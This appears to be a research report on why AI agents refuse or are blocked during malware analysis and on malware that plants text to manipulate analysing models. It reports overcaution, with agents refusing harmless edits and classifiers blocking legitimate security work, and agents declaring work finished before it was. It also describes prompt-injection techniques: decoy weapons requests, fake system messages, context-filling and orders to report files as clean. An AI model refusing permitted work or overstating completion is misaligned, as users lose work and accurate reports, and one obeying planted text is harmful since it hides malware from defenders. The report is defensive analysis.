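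This is suggestive, but the paper says the team reworded "refused prompts". If the team sent only those again, the refusal rate could hardly have gone up, because the accepted requests had no second chance to be refused. Models sometimes answer a request they refused a moment earlier, so some of the drop may be due to chance. Sending the original wording again would have shown how much, but Campbell and colleagues report no such control. They also present the test as evidence about offensive terms, but their instructions for the rewording kept those terms in, so the test provides no causal evidence about vocabulary.

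Campbell also reports that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that was already happening. Campbell gives no figures for this, and says the benefit disappeared when the request included offensive terms or a claim of authorisation.

Saebo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on newer models. They took 50 of their programs and added one of four explanations to the requests, such as a university assignment or a commissioned penetration test. The explanations made little difference for three of the five models. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 39 of 73 safe requests without an explanation, but only 27 to 37 with one, depending on which one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests when they came with an explanation. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's refusals in the main test came from the classifier, so the explanations may have made the classifier more likely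 to block requests. They ran each request only once, so some of the change could also be chance.

Explaining a request can also make harmless code look like a security matter. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to deobfuscate a harmless JavaScript program. The model accepted the plain request in all five runs. When Guzmán Lorenzo presented the same program in a security context, the automatic scoring recorded a refusal in all five. But the scoring counted any reply containing the word "malware" as a refusal, and a helpful answer might include that word. Guzmán Lorenzo checked only ten runs by hand across the whole experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

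Jones and colleagues want agents to inspect the target before deciding whether to refuse, but found little sign that agents do so. In their tests, refusals depended almost entirely on the wording of the request and hardly at all on the system the agent was working on. An analyst's isolated lab may therefore do little to prevent refusals, even though the agent could check that the machine has no route to other networks.

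### When an agent meets a refusal partway through a job

In a chat, the user sees a refusal immediately and can try again, but an agent's user may be away for the whole run and see only the final report. If a subagent refuses to explain the function that contacts the C2 server, and the main agent writes its report from the explanations it did receive, the report may not mention a C2 channel. A reader could then conclude that the malware doesn't have one.

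Campbell and colleagues warn about silent failures of this kind but did not test any agents. *1GC-7RC* (2026) reports some that turned up by accident in a test of agents doing machine learning research. Some agents refused to edit the harmless files they had been given, on the grounds that they might be malicious. Those runs typically ended with no edits and an empty output folder, and the explanation appeared only in the logs. The team then added a note about the files to every agent's instructions, but Claude Opus 4.7 still refused in one run. The note also mentioned internal system reminders, so the refusals may have come from the same malware reminder that disrupted ordinary programming in Claude Code.

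Automatic scoring can also hide refusals. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents with restricted permissions, safety systems intervened in 98 runs and ended 73 of them. The scoring recorded 70 of those 73 as failures. In 51 of them, the researchers knew an agent could solve the task, so the intervention may have prevented a success. All 98 interventions occurred on 16 of the 89 tasks, one of which was about designing proteins. This supports the suspicion that blocks cluster on certain jobs.

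Tests of malware analysis can also mistake refusals for a lack of skill. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o scored badly at deobfuscating malicious JavaScript, and traced this to a safety filter that had rejected the requests. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) asks models multiple-choice questions about malware and reports accuracy alongside the number of answers that its software could read. A refusal would presumably count as unreadable, like a reply in the wrong format. *CTI-REALM* (2026) grades the detection rules that agents write on their syntax and specificity, so an agent that declined to write a rule could get the same low mark as one that wrote a useless rule.

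The timing of a refusal also matters. In Saebo and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra refused immediately in 863 of 865 cases, which costs almost nothing and is easy to notice. Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before refusing, and GPT-5.6 Terra about 367,000. The user pays for those tokens and may be left with an unfinished job. In 12 of the runs that these two models refused, the agent had already saved a working demonstration or exploit, so the refusal came too late to withhold it.

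Refusals did not increase as alarming material built up in a session when Saebo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 programs. The agent had to explain a flaw, then demonstrate it, then exploit it. It refused 41 times when it kept its earlier work between steps and 44 times when each step began in a fresh session. This is one model in a single set of runs, and the sessions contained ordinary vulnerable software, so results might differ in a session full of decompiled malware.

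## Whether different models draw the same line

An analyst whose agent refuses a job can turn to another provider's model, go back to an older version, open the same model in a different program, or try again later. Whether any of this helps depends on how consistent the refusals are, and there are four kinds of consistency to consider:

- Consistency between providers means that Claude and GPT, for example, accept and refuse the same requests.
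- Consistency between versions means that a new release of a model treats a request as the previous release did.
- Consistency between products means that a model gives the same result in its maker's coding agent, in another company's harness and through the API.
- Consistency between runs means that a request gets the same treatment each time someone sends it to the same model in the same product.

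Security companies already plan around differences between models. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing vendors towards using several models and hosting open-weight models themselves. A second model is a useful backup only if it accepts some requests that the first refuses.

### Equal refusal rates can hide disagreement

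If two models each refuse 10 of the same 100 requests, a table of refusal rates will show 10% for both, whether they refuse the same ten or different ones. One might refuse ten unpacking jobs while the other refuses ten requests for stand-in C2 servers.

To measure agreement, a researcher has to compare the models request by request. In this invented example, model A refuses 10 of 100 requests, model B refuses 20, and 8 of the refusals overlap:

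| | B refuses | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A accepts | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The models both refuse 8 requests and both accept 78, so they agree on 86. Two models that accept most requests will agree often even if their refusals are unrelated. If A refused a random 10% of requests and B a random 20%, they would both refuse 2% (0.10 × 0.20) and both accept 72% (0.90 × 0.80). They would therefore agree by chance on 74 requests in 100.

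Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything less. The two models that each refused 10 requests would have a kappa of 1 if they refused the same ten, and about −0.11 if they had no refusals in common.

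A difference in strictness also lowers kappa. Since B refuses twice as many requests as A, their kappa could not exceed about 0.62, even if B refused all ten requests that A refuses. The actual overlap of 8 is close to that limit, so the two models treat similar requests as dangerous, but B has a lower threshold for refusing. For an analyst, A is a much more useful backup to B than B is to A, because A would accept 12 of the 20 requests that B refuses, while B would accept only 2 of the 10 that A refuses.

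Kappa is also hard to interpret if a model's decisions vary between runs. Suppose a model always accepts 80 of 100 requests and refuses each of the other 20 half the time. Two runs would each refuse about 10 requests and would agree on about 90, for a kappa of about 0.44, almost the same as the figure for A and B. A researcher who ran each model only once couldn't tell whether the two models differed or whether each was unpredictable.

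### Where providers differ most

Models with similar refusal rates may still refuse different requests, but a large gap in rates proves that they disagree. When Saebo and colleagues asked models to explain flaws in 430 programs, GPT-6 Astra refused 5 requests and Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 209. Even if Opus 5.5 refused all five that Astra did, the two models treated at least about 204 requests differently, nearly half the total. Some of the Opus 5.5 refusals were switches to an older model.

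The models agreed much more on working exploits, which five of the seven closed models refused every time. Providers therefore seem to agree most on plainly offensive work and to differ more on reading and explaining code, which is what a malware analyst mostly needs. Models also differed on defensive work in the student contest, where Claude refused about three times as often as Llama, though those models were from 2024.

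Models can also give the same bad answer. The three that Segal and colleagues tested all agreed to collect password files and erase the logs.

### The nuclear-sabotage benchmark

The most demanding public comparison of models on real malware is *Sol Searching*, a benchmark published in July 2026 by Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne. It uses fast16, a Windows toolkit from 2005. *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models*, a forum post by Brownie2019 that reproduces SecurityWeek's report, says fast16 targeted LS-DYNA, engineering software that Iran appears to have used in its nuclear weapons programme.

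Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of the study, explains why a quick analysis of the fast16 sample fails. The main file looks like an ordinary Windows service, but it contains an encrypted set of scripts and a driver that resembles a rootkit, which is malware that hides deep in the operating system. The driver actually holds 101 rules for finding and altering code inside other programs. To learn what fast16 was for, an analyst has to apply those rules to candidate programs and work out what the changes would do.

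Each agent received the sample, the disassembler IDA Pro, written instructions on method and a workspace with no network access. It first had to produce fully annotated IDA databases for the main file and its hidden components. SentinelLABS required these because an agent can write a plausible report by guesswork, while names and data types in a database are easy to check against the code. The agent could start explaining how the program runs only after the databases passed review.

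Seven further stages added new evidence. The agent had to examine one LS-DYNA installer, then examine many versions and recognise that most were not effective targets. It then had to reject two unrelated engineering programs, test another company's theory about the intended target, compare its findings with public reports, write a publishable report, and reconsider its conclusions when new files arrived.

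The researchers assessed the quality of each agent's technical decisions and how long it sustained that quality. They did not reduce the results to a numerical score:

| Model | How far it got | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed all eight stages in each of three runs | Declared some work finished too early, then found and repaired the faults |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Further than GPT-5.5, but not to the end | Declared work ready before fixing visible defects |
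| GPT-5.5 | Stage one | Never assembled its work into a complete package |
| GLM-5.2 | A decent attempt at stage one, in a single run on a $100 budget | Lost 113 functions from its database and had to restore them |

Sol found that some of fast16's rules also matched code in the two unrelated programs, and mistakenly suggested that the toolkit might be a general compatibility component rather than a weapon. It then checked whether the matches in each program added up to a meaningful set of changes. The matches in LS-DYNA did, but those in the other two were scattered fragments. Sol withdrew the theory, kept the measurements and marked the idea as rejected so that later work would not rely on it.

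The failures in this benchmark seem to come from a lack of skill and persistence. SentinelLABS reports no refusals, and GPT-5.5 sometimes worked without interruption for a day or two, which would be unlikely if it were blocked often. The lack of reported refusals is notable because agents in the later stages had to find out which other programs a sabotage tool could affect, and a cautious safeguard might have misclassified that as choosing new targets.

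An earlier trial, run before SentinelLABS standardised the benchmark, covered more providers. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.2 and a DeepSeek reasoning model all failed to triage fast16 on their own. At best they concluded that it was a rootkit, the same mistake most human analysts made at first. As assistants, however, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 cut a job that would take an expert three weeks to 8–10 hours for someone less experienced. The five models seem to have misunderstood fast16 in the same way, but someone reading only a table of successes and failures could easily mistake this for a shared reluctance to analyse it.

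Ordinary users might still meet refusals, because SentinelLABS does not state what level of access its accounts had, although it discusses OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for verified defenders. The benchmark also covers a single sample and few runs, and its operators intervened at important moments. The ranking may have changed since July. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a September webinar, reports that two of the six model families tested finished.

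Reverse engineering is difficult enough that an empty or poor result, even from the best model, could easily be a failed attempt rather than a refusal. In August, Spence and colleagues tested five models, including Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, on their 262 compiled programs. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average score of 61.4%, but fully solved only 31.5% of the programs.

### From one Claude version to the next

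Users have complained about particular versions of Claude since early 2026, but their complaints don't show a steady trend. gentic.news relayed paying users' reports that Opus 4.6 had begun to block requests containing basic security vocabulary, even in new sessions. The error message suggested switching to an older Sonnet model. Some users suspected that Anthropic was applying increasingly strict checks to their accounts, but they could not confirm it.

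Other people were doing serious malware analysis with the same version. Red Sky Alliance's *Automated LLM Malware Analysis*, another repost of SentinelOne's research, describes a system with one subagent for each reverse-engineering tool. One Opus 4.6 agent directed the work and another wrote the report, while the subagents ran on Sonnet 4.6. A laboratory could hardly have relied on this system if Opus 4.6 had blocked most mentions of security. The users who complained may have had different accounts, worded their requests differently or attracted attention in an earlier session.

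Opus 4.7 drew more complaints. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports on Claude Code's GitHub page in April 2026 of Anthropic's usage-policy classifier flagging apparently harmless content. Such reports had been increasing since October 2025. The content included teaching text for a cybersecurity lab, work in structural biology and prompts written in Russian. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi considered the model a substantial improvement overall but also noted "rather strange refusals in places they don't belong".

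These complaints are hard to attribute to the model alone. Claude Code was still attaching its malware reminder to files that month, and rentierdigital.xyz blames the reminder for some refusals. A user who saw Claude Code refuse to edit a file might not know whether the classifier, the reminder or the model's training was responsible, and each would need a different fix.

The reports don't always make the version clear, either. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the user listed both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 as the model. Anyone counting complaints by version would have to guess where to put this one.

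Anthropic later made the classifiers stricter for Fable 5 and then loosened them for Opus 5, mainly for people reviewing source code. Even so, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a similar problem in November. The blogger, a senior product engineer, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the blogger controlled. The agent found a flaw with a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it while it was dealing with the flaw. The blogger adds that the older model Claude recommends in such cases also tries to block protective work.

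If an older version refuses mostly the same requests as the newer one, switching to it as a backup will rarely help, and the analyst may get weaker work when it does. Moving to a newer version may not improve the work either. SentinelLABS was not certain that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 on its investigations.

### One model in several products

Changing the harness helps only if the harness caused the refusal. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, another Cursor thread, a reply on Cursor's behalf says the error comes from Anthropic and Cursor only passes it on. The reply calls Opus 4.7's filters noticeably stricter than those of 4.6, reports many false positives on legitimate code, and suggests GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Sonnet 4.6 instead. A user who moved from Claude Code to Cursor would no longer get Claude Code's malware reminder but would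 still be subject to Anthropic's classifier.

The product can also affect what happens after a block. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, the automatic switch from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 works in the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work). A program that calls the API without its own fallback would receive the refusal instead. One user might therefore report a slightly worse answer and another a refusal, even though the same classifier made the same decision.

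Access can also vary between products. Some of the complaints in April came from users whose approved exemptions for cyber work had no effect through the API, perhaps for administrative reasons. On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, Anthropic currently offers only its Defense tier, so a company's red team on an Enterprise plan can get access that a freelancer with the same skills cannot.

Two accounts of Claude Code from spring 2026 show how hard it is to compare reports. Botelho's workshop in May used it to take a live sample from triage to detection rules, apparently without a refusal. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a refusal from around the same time, when its author was studying the Shai-Hulud malware. Shai-Hulud had hijacked a package for the password manager Bitwarden and searched victims' machines for the login tokens of coding agents, including Claude Code.

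The newsletter's author asked Claude Code which files the installation script searched, how it encoded the data it took and where it sent that data, and Claude Code refused. These are standard questions about an information stealer, and the answers would supply indicators for a detection rule. But Botelho and the newsletter's author used different samples and made different requests, and the newsletter's author reconstructed the wording from memory. The difference in responses could come from the malware, the phrasing, the account or chance.

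### The same request on different days

Antipov (2026) reports in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, that industry representatives complain of inconsistent responses. They say the same request can get a detailed answer, a safely shortened version or a complete refusal on different days, even after a provider has verified them. Antipov names no model, task or number of attempts for this claim, so it is anecdotal.

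The Cursor user who named two model versions wrote that blocks became more frequent as they repeated exactly the same simple prompt, such as changing a setting from true to false. The user was doing ordinary programming, but an analyst who repeats a step after an interruption could have the same experience.

Chance can explain much of this inconsistency. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and if a model has a probability *p* of refusing a particular request, two separate attempts will produce different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 30%, the outcomes will differ 42% of the time. An analyst who gets an answer on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday may therefore be using a system that hasn't changed. The three-to-two split among the five Claude Code subagents may be an example.

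A classifier's decisions can vary in the same way even if the classifier itself isn't random. If it checks the model's reply as well as the request, a differently worded reply may cross its threshold. But chance doesn't explain a steady increase in blocks, which could happen because each attempt leaves more material in the session, because the provider has begun to watch the account more closely, or because the provider has adjusted the classifier without changing the model's name.

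An analyst could separate these causes by sending the same request many times in fresh sessions, on several days and from more than one account. Variation within a day would point to randomness. A sudden change between days on every account would suggest the provider had changed something, while a change on only one account would suggest account-level checks. None of the complaints includes a test like this.

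### GPT, Gemini and open-weight models

The detailed complaints are mostly about Claude, but this doesn't show that Claude refuses most often. A popular coding agent with a public page for reporting faults will collect more complaints than a less popular one with the same refusal rate. More than 30 reports in a month show that Anthropic had a problem, but calculating a refusal rate from them would require knowing how many people made similar requests, how many were blocked, and how many of those reported it.

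GPT models can refuse heavily too. Before OpenAI verified the account, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 runs on Kassianik and colleagues' hacking puzzles. Practitioners' reports are less specific. According to Antipov, an employee of a smartphone component maker told reporters that a model stops working as soon as it recognises a security task, but the article doesn't name the model. The company was outside the verified-access programmes, so its experience may not reflect that of approved analysts.

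Gemini appears in these accounts mainly as an alternative to Claude. Gen Digital's unpacker and the rule-writing system Trident show that Gemini will do at least some malware analysis, but successful projects are a biased sample, as complaints are. A team whose model refused at the start would probably have chosen another model and written about that one.

Open-weight models avoid some kinds of inconsistency. A copy on the analyst's own machine stays the same until the analyst replaces it, and no provider's classifier or account check screens its requests. It can still answer differently between runs or refuse because of its training. These advantages are weaker when another company hosts the model, as in SentinelLABS's GLM-5.2 run, because the host can change the software or add filters.

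### What a proper comparison would contain

Jones and colleagues point out that most agent benchmarks in cybersecurity measure how well agents complete offensive tasks and neglect when they should refuse. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), which tests agents on 100 web and API exercises, lists Claude Opus 5 with 22 solved and Claude Haiku 5.5 with none. A model could score zero because it is weak or because it was blocked, so the site is right to have a separate section for refusals. Web attacks are a poor substitute for malware analysis, though, so malware analysts need a separate test.

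Such a test should cover deobfuscation, unpacking, annotation, detection rules and sandbox tooling. Each analysis request should be paired with a request to improve the same malware sample, because otherwise a model that accepts everything would look ideal. For example, a request to skip StealC's licence check in a debugger could be paired with a request to remove the check from the file. Experts should decide in advance which requests a model ought to accept, and record where they disagree, so that the test can measure whether models are right as well as whether they agree with each other.

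Researchers could separate reluctance from lack of skill by pairing each malicious sample with a harmless program that has the same structure and protections. Spence and colleagues' synthetic malware shows that they can build realistic programs for this purpose. If an agent unpacks the harmless program but not the malicious one, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. If it fails on both, the result reveals little about where it draws the line.

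The test should vary one thing at a time. It should present the same request in plain and alarming vocabulary, with and without a true explanation, and from ordinary and verified accounts. Each model should run once in a common harness, to compare the models themselves, and again in its maker's own coding agent, which is how analysts use it. Some tasks should be sent as a single request and others in pieces, since Irregular warns that refusal policies can fail when a user splits up a task.

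Graders should read the outputs and record whether the agent gave a full answer, a degraded one, a deflection or a denial. Researchers should also log whether a classifier intervened, another model took over or the run failed for technical reasons. Without these records, a switch from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 could count as a refusal in one study and a success in another.

Researchers need to run each request several times on different days and record the date, model version and harness version. They can then compare the agreement between two models with each model's agreement with itself. They also need many different requests. With 100, the kappa of 0.46 in the invented example would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.72, compatible with anything from slight to substantial agreement. With 1,000, the interval would shrink to about 0.38 to 0.54.

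## Malware written to make the analysing model refuse

Malware authors can also cause refusals on purpose by planting in a sample text that does nothing on a victim's machine and is there only for an AI model to read. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls this "AI-analysis evasion" and reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has tracked it since January 2025.

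Planted text can work because a model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents as one stream of text. The harness can label the two parts, but the model has no dependable way to keep them separate. The model may therefore follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Packers and debugger checks hinder the tools that read or run a program, while planted text targets a later step, when an automated pipeline extracts text from the sample and passes it to a model.

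A coding agent is more exposed to planted text than a scanner that calls a model once per file. The agent reads text from the sample whenever it opens a script, extracts strings or annotates a function, and that text stays in the session. One such paragraph can therefore disrupt later steps that don't involve the file it came from.

### Refusals, clean verdicts and exhaustion

Malware authors have used planted text for three purposes:

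- To provoke a refusal, they include a request that models decline or a topic that classifiers block. The safeguard may then react as if the analyst had made the request.
- To get a clean verdict, they include an order to report the file as harmless, or a false account of what the program does.
- To exhaust the model's capacity to read, they add so much filler that the malicious code falls outside the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or is hard to find within it.

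Malware that tells a model to report it as clean succeeds only if the model follows the instruction, and models often don't. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early sample whose text told the model to ignore its previous instructions, an attack that failed against some models. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the sample looked incomplete, like a test run or early experiment.

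Malware can make a model refuse without getting it to follow planted instructions. A classifier may block the exchange because a dangerous topic appears in it, even if the main model would have recognised the text as a decoy. Making models better at resisting planted instructions may therefore do little to prevent these refusals. However, a refusal helps the attacker only if the analyst or the pipeline fails to act on it, while a convincing but false verdict that the file is clean can do damage even in a pipeline that handles refusals well.

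### GuardBreaker

In September 2026 the security company ESET described in *GuardBreaker* an attempt to provoke a refusal during a real attack. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets the transport and energy sectors, made the attempt in a script it used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports that the group has previously broken into networks and handed targets over to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

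The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a loader that only UAC-0099 uses. The attackers had added a comment containing a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. The computer ignores comments when it runs the script, but ESET concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to react to the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

ESET's evidence is about what the group intended, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports name no model or security product that the comment defeated. UAC-0099 apparently thought its targets might use AI to analyse malware. In other recent attacks, its malware had similarly checked for analysis tools such as IDA. But a comment takes almost no effort to add, so the group could have added it without much confidence that it would work.

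The comment could hide the malware only if the pipeline passed it to the model, a safeguard treated it as the analyst's own request, and the pipeline let the script through without an answer from the model. Any other scanner in use would also have to miss the script.

Verified access programmes might not prevent the refusal, because they loosen safeguards on cyber work and the decoy is about nuclear weapons. Cisco Talos argued in August that each organisation should be able to choose its own guardrails, so that an adversary can't disrupt an investigation, deliberately or by accident. That could help with blocks on malware analysis, but a provider is much less likely to let customers switch off its safeguards on nuclear weapons, so defenders have to handle this kind of decoy in their analysis pipeline.

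### Malicious packages and a macOS backdoor

Attackers had already tried the same trick in June on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. SC Media reports that a campaign called Hades affected 23 package versions. Its data-stealing program opened with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, which researchers at the security company Socket thought was probably meant to trigger a refusal.

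The position of the text matters because some tools give the model the beginning of a file without clearly marking it as untrusted. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes a warning from Socket's report that a weak pipeline might refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before it gets to the malware.

ESET cites a finding by StepSecurity, another security company, that the same broader campaign also included an instruction telling the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. In a separate incident, a JavaScript package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malicious script.

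SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in a macOS backdoor, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea with high confidence. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as memory shortages, full disks and repeated failures, formatted to imitate the way a harness separates its own instructions from data. SentinelLABS believes the malware's author wanted the session to appear to be breaking down so that the model would abort, cut short or refuse the analysis, but reports no test of whether this works.

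Fake faults could be harder to notice than a request for weapons advice. An analyst who sees an out-of-memory error may blame the software and move on to the next file without suspecting that the sample caused it.

Shai-Hulud, the malware that hijacked a Bitwarden package, seems to have been designed to make one provider's models refuse. Dataminr reports that alleged source code for version 3.0, which appeared online in May 2026, contained strings meant to make Anthropic's models refuse. SentinelLABS also describes a string in leaked Shai-Hulud code intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it. Such a string is one possible reason why Claude Code refused to answer questions about Shai-Hulud from AppSec Santa's author.

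### How often planted text works

Fetterman's study, published in October 2026, covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. Talos found them with CAIRN, which *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes as a toolkit for hunting and classifying malware that involves AI. Because CAIRN searches specifically for text addressed to AI systems, the samples show how attackers use such text but not how common it is.

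The oldest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. A comment at the top tells AI tools that the script is harmless and describes a mathematical task that the code doesn't perform. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None was a variant of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had copied only the comment.

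*Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) mentions planted text that other attackers designed for particular language models. MANTLEMAZE, one of the four families, contains planted text and also exploits flawed drivers to disable a machine's security software.

The best techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. Cadieux gives this figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman gives it only for the best ones, so the average across all techniques is presumably lower.

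The 35% covers outcomes that favour the attacker, and neither summary of the results counts refusals separately. Refusals may make up only a small part of the 35%, because Cadieux describes the effect as steering the model's verdict, and FRUITSHELL's much-copied comment is meant to get a clean verdict.

Results also vary greatly between models. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) planted text in 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified, without changing what the programs did. Direct orders to the model never produced a benign verdict, but a coherent, false account of each program as legitimate software produced 30 benign verdicts. The same kind of account never produced one from GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7.

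GPT-5.5 Pro did give a milder verdict than "malicious" for 25 programs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 15. The planted text may not have caused all of these verdicts. Choi and colleagues chose the programs by Gemini's original verdicts, so these two models might have rated some of them as only suspicious without it.

Text planted to get a clean verdict can also cause a refusal. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) added comments with false safety claims to 100 malicious or abusive scripts and tested seven models in 18,400 calls. With as few as 20 of these comments in a script, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 or more, some models treated the script as more suspicious, but at least two of the most advanced ones sometimes returned garbled text or refused. A pipeline that blocks a script only on a clear verdict of "malicious" would then let it through.

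Cloudflare left malformed replies out of at least some of its detection rates. These rates, like GPT-6 Astra's score on graded runs alone, exclude the outcome that an attacker trying to cause a refusal wants.

In the same test, large file size hindered detection more reliably than planted comments did. The models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, with or without the comments. Cloudflare also reports that average detection fell from 67% to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%. File size probably explains much of this difference, because the same number of comments is a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files anyway.

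### Treating the sample as evidence

Fetterman's main advice is to build pipelines that treat text inside a sample "as evidence, never as instruction". The harness can tell the model that everything in the sample may come from an attacker, and enclose the sample's text in markers. Since the macOS backdoor imitates such markers, the harness should generate new ones for each session and remove any lookalikes from the sample.

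Instructions of this kind help, but they aren't enough. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini to distrust claims inside a program and verify them, the number of malicious programs it judged benign fell from 29 to 15, out of 35. The test did not measure refusals.

### Passing on features instead of raw text

Keeping planted text away from the model is safer. The pipeline can give the model extracted features, such as the file type, the system functions a program calls and a record of its behaviour in a sandbox. For scripts, Cloudflare recommends removing comments and replacing variable names with neutral ones. Stripping the comments would have removed GuardBreaker's decoy without changing what the script does.

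Compiled programs are more difficult because planted text can sit among the same readable strings as the C2 addresses and file names an analyst needs. Extraction alone doesn't solve this. Choi and colleagues' system converted each program into a structured summary before the model saw it, but the false account still reached the model through the summary's strings and metadata.

One solution is to have ordinary software check a file's claims before the model reads them. If the text suggests that the file comes from a well-known company, the software can check the digital signature and label the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. It can also withhold long passages of ordinary language from the model while passing on addresses, file paths and function names. Analysts should be able to see the withheld text, since it may contain useful evidence such as a ransom note.

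A coding agent needs these filters on every tool that reads the sample. If the pipeline removes comments from a script but the agent can open the original with its file-reading tool, the planted text will reach the model anyway. The same applies to a subagent that receives a raw function to explain.

### A refusal is not a clean verdict

No filter will catch everything, so the pipeline has to handle refusals safely. BugsToday's rule is that a refusal should trigger escalation, not approval. The pipeline therefore needs a "not analysed" result, separate from "no threat found", for whenever the model doesn't return a complete and valid answer.

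The pipeline should record a sample as "not analysed" if the model refuses explicitly, a classifier blocks it, the reply is garbled, the session aborts or the report covers only part of the file. To catch partial reports, the pipeline can keep its own list of the sample's files and functions and compare it with what the model covered. The model's statement that it has finished is weak evidence if the sample may have manipulated the model.

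Choi and colleagues ranked verdicts by the response each would trigger and placed "unknown" closer to "benign" than to "suspicious", because nobody acts immediately on a file that the model declined to classify. An attacker who can't get a "benign" verdict may therefore gain nearly as much from an "unknown" one.

After a refusal, the pipeline can automatically retry in a fresh session without the suspected text, perhaps with a fallback model. If that fails, the sample should go to a person, along with the passage that seems to have caused the refusal. When the provider reports the policy area behind a block, as Anthropic does, it can help identify planted text. Malware analysis can be expected to trigger blocks for cyber content, so a block for weapons content suggests that someone planted the text.

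Attackers can exploit escalation too. ESET warns that they could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review, causing delays. An attacker who submitted thousands of files with decoys could fill the analysts' queue and hide a more important sample among them. Analysts can limit the damage by sorting "not analysed" files by what other tools found and by grouping files that contain the same planted text.

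### Keeping conventional scanning alongside

Conventional tools don't follow instructions or refuse requests. Socket's researchers note that YARA rules, entropy checks, deobfuscation and behavioural rules still worked on the Hades packages. ESET's Juraj Janosik told Markovic that AI analysis needs support from several such layers, some of which may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells products of this kind, but the way these tools work also supports the argument. For example, an analysis sandbox runs a script and records what it downloads, and comments in the script don't affect how it runs.

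However, conventional scanners can also miss malware. The macOS backdoor sample reached VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and about a month later none of the static scanners there detected it.

Changes meant to fool a model can also accidentally interfere with a conventional scanner. Windows Defender originally detected 39 of the 50 malicious Windows programs that Choi and colleagues collected, but missed 10 of those 39 after the team added its text and altered the metadata. The changes altered file features that Defender uses to recognise malware, although it doesn't interpret the false account in the text. Static scanning and AI analysis can therefore fail on the same file. Running the sample provides a more independent check, because the planted text doesn't change the program's behaviour.

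### Planted text as a sign of malware

Planted text can also reveal the malware, because the text must be readable to affect the model. Fetterman infers that such text must always be in plain form and is therefore always detectable. Cadieux advises security teams to treat commands addressed to analysis systems inside a program as suspicious. A simple YARA rule matching FRUITSHELL's comment would have detected the nine scripts that contained copies of it.

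A detection rule that matches exact wording will miss a reworded version of the same message. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, argues that defenders should label these attacks by the attacker's goal, since the same goal can be worded in many ways. A scanner could look for any passage that addresses an AI system and tries to influence its verdict or stop its work. It should repeat the search after each stage of unpacking, because a packer can hide planted text along with the rest of the program.

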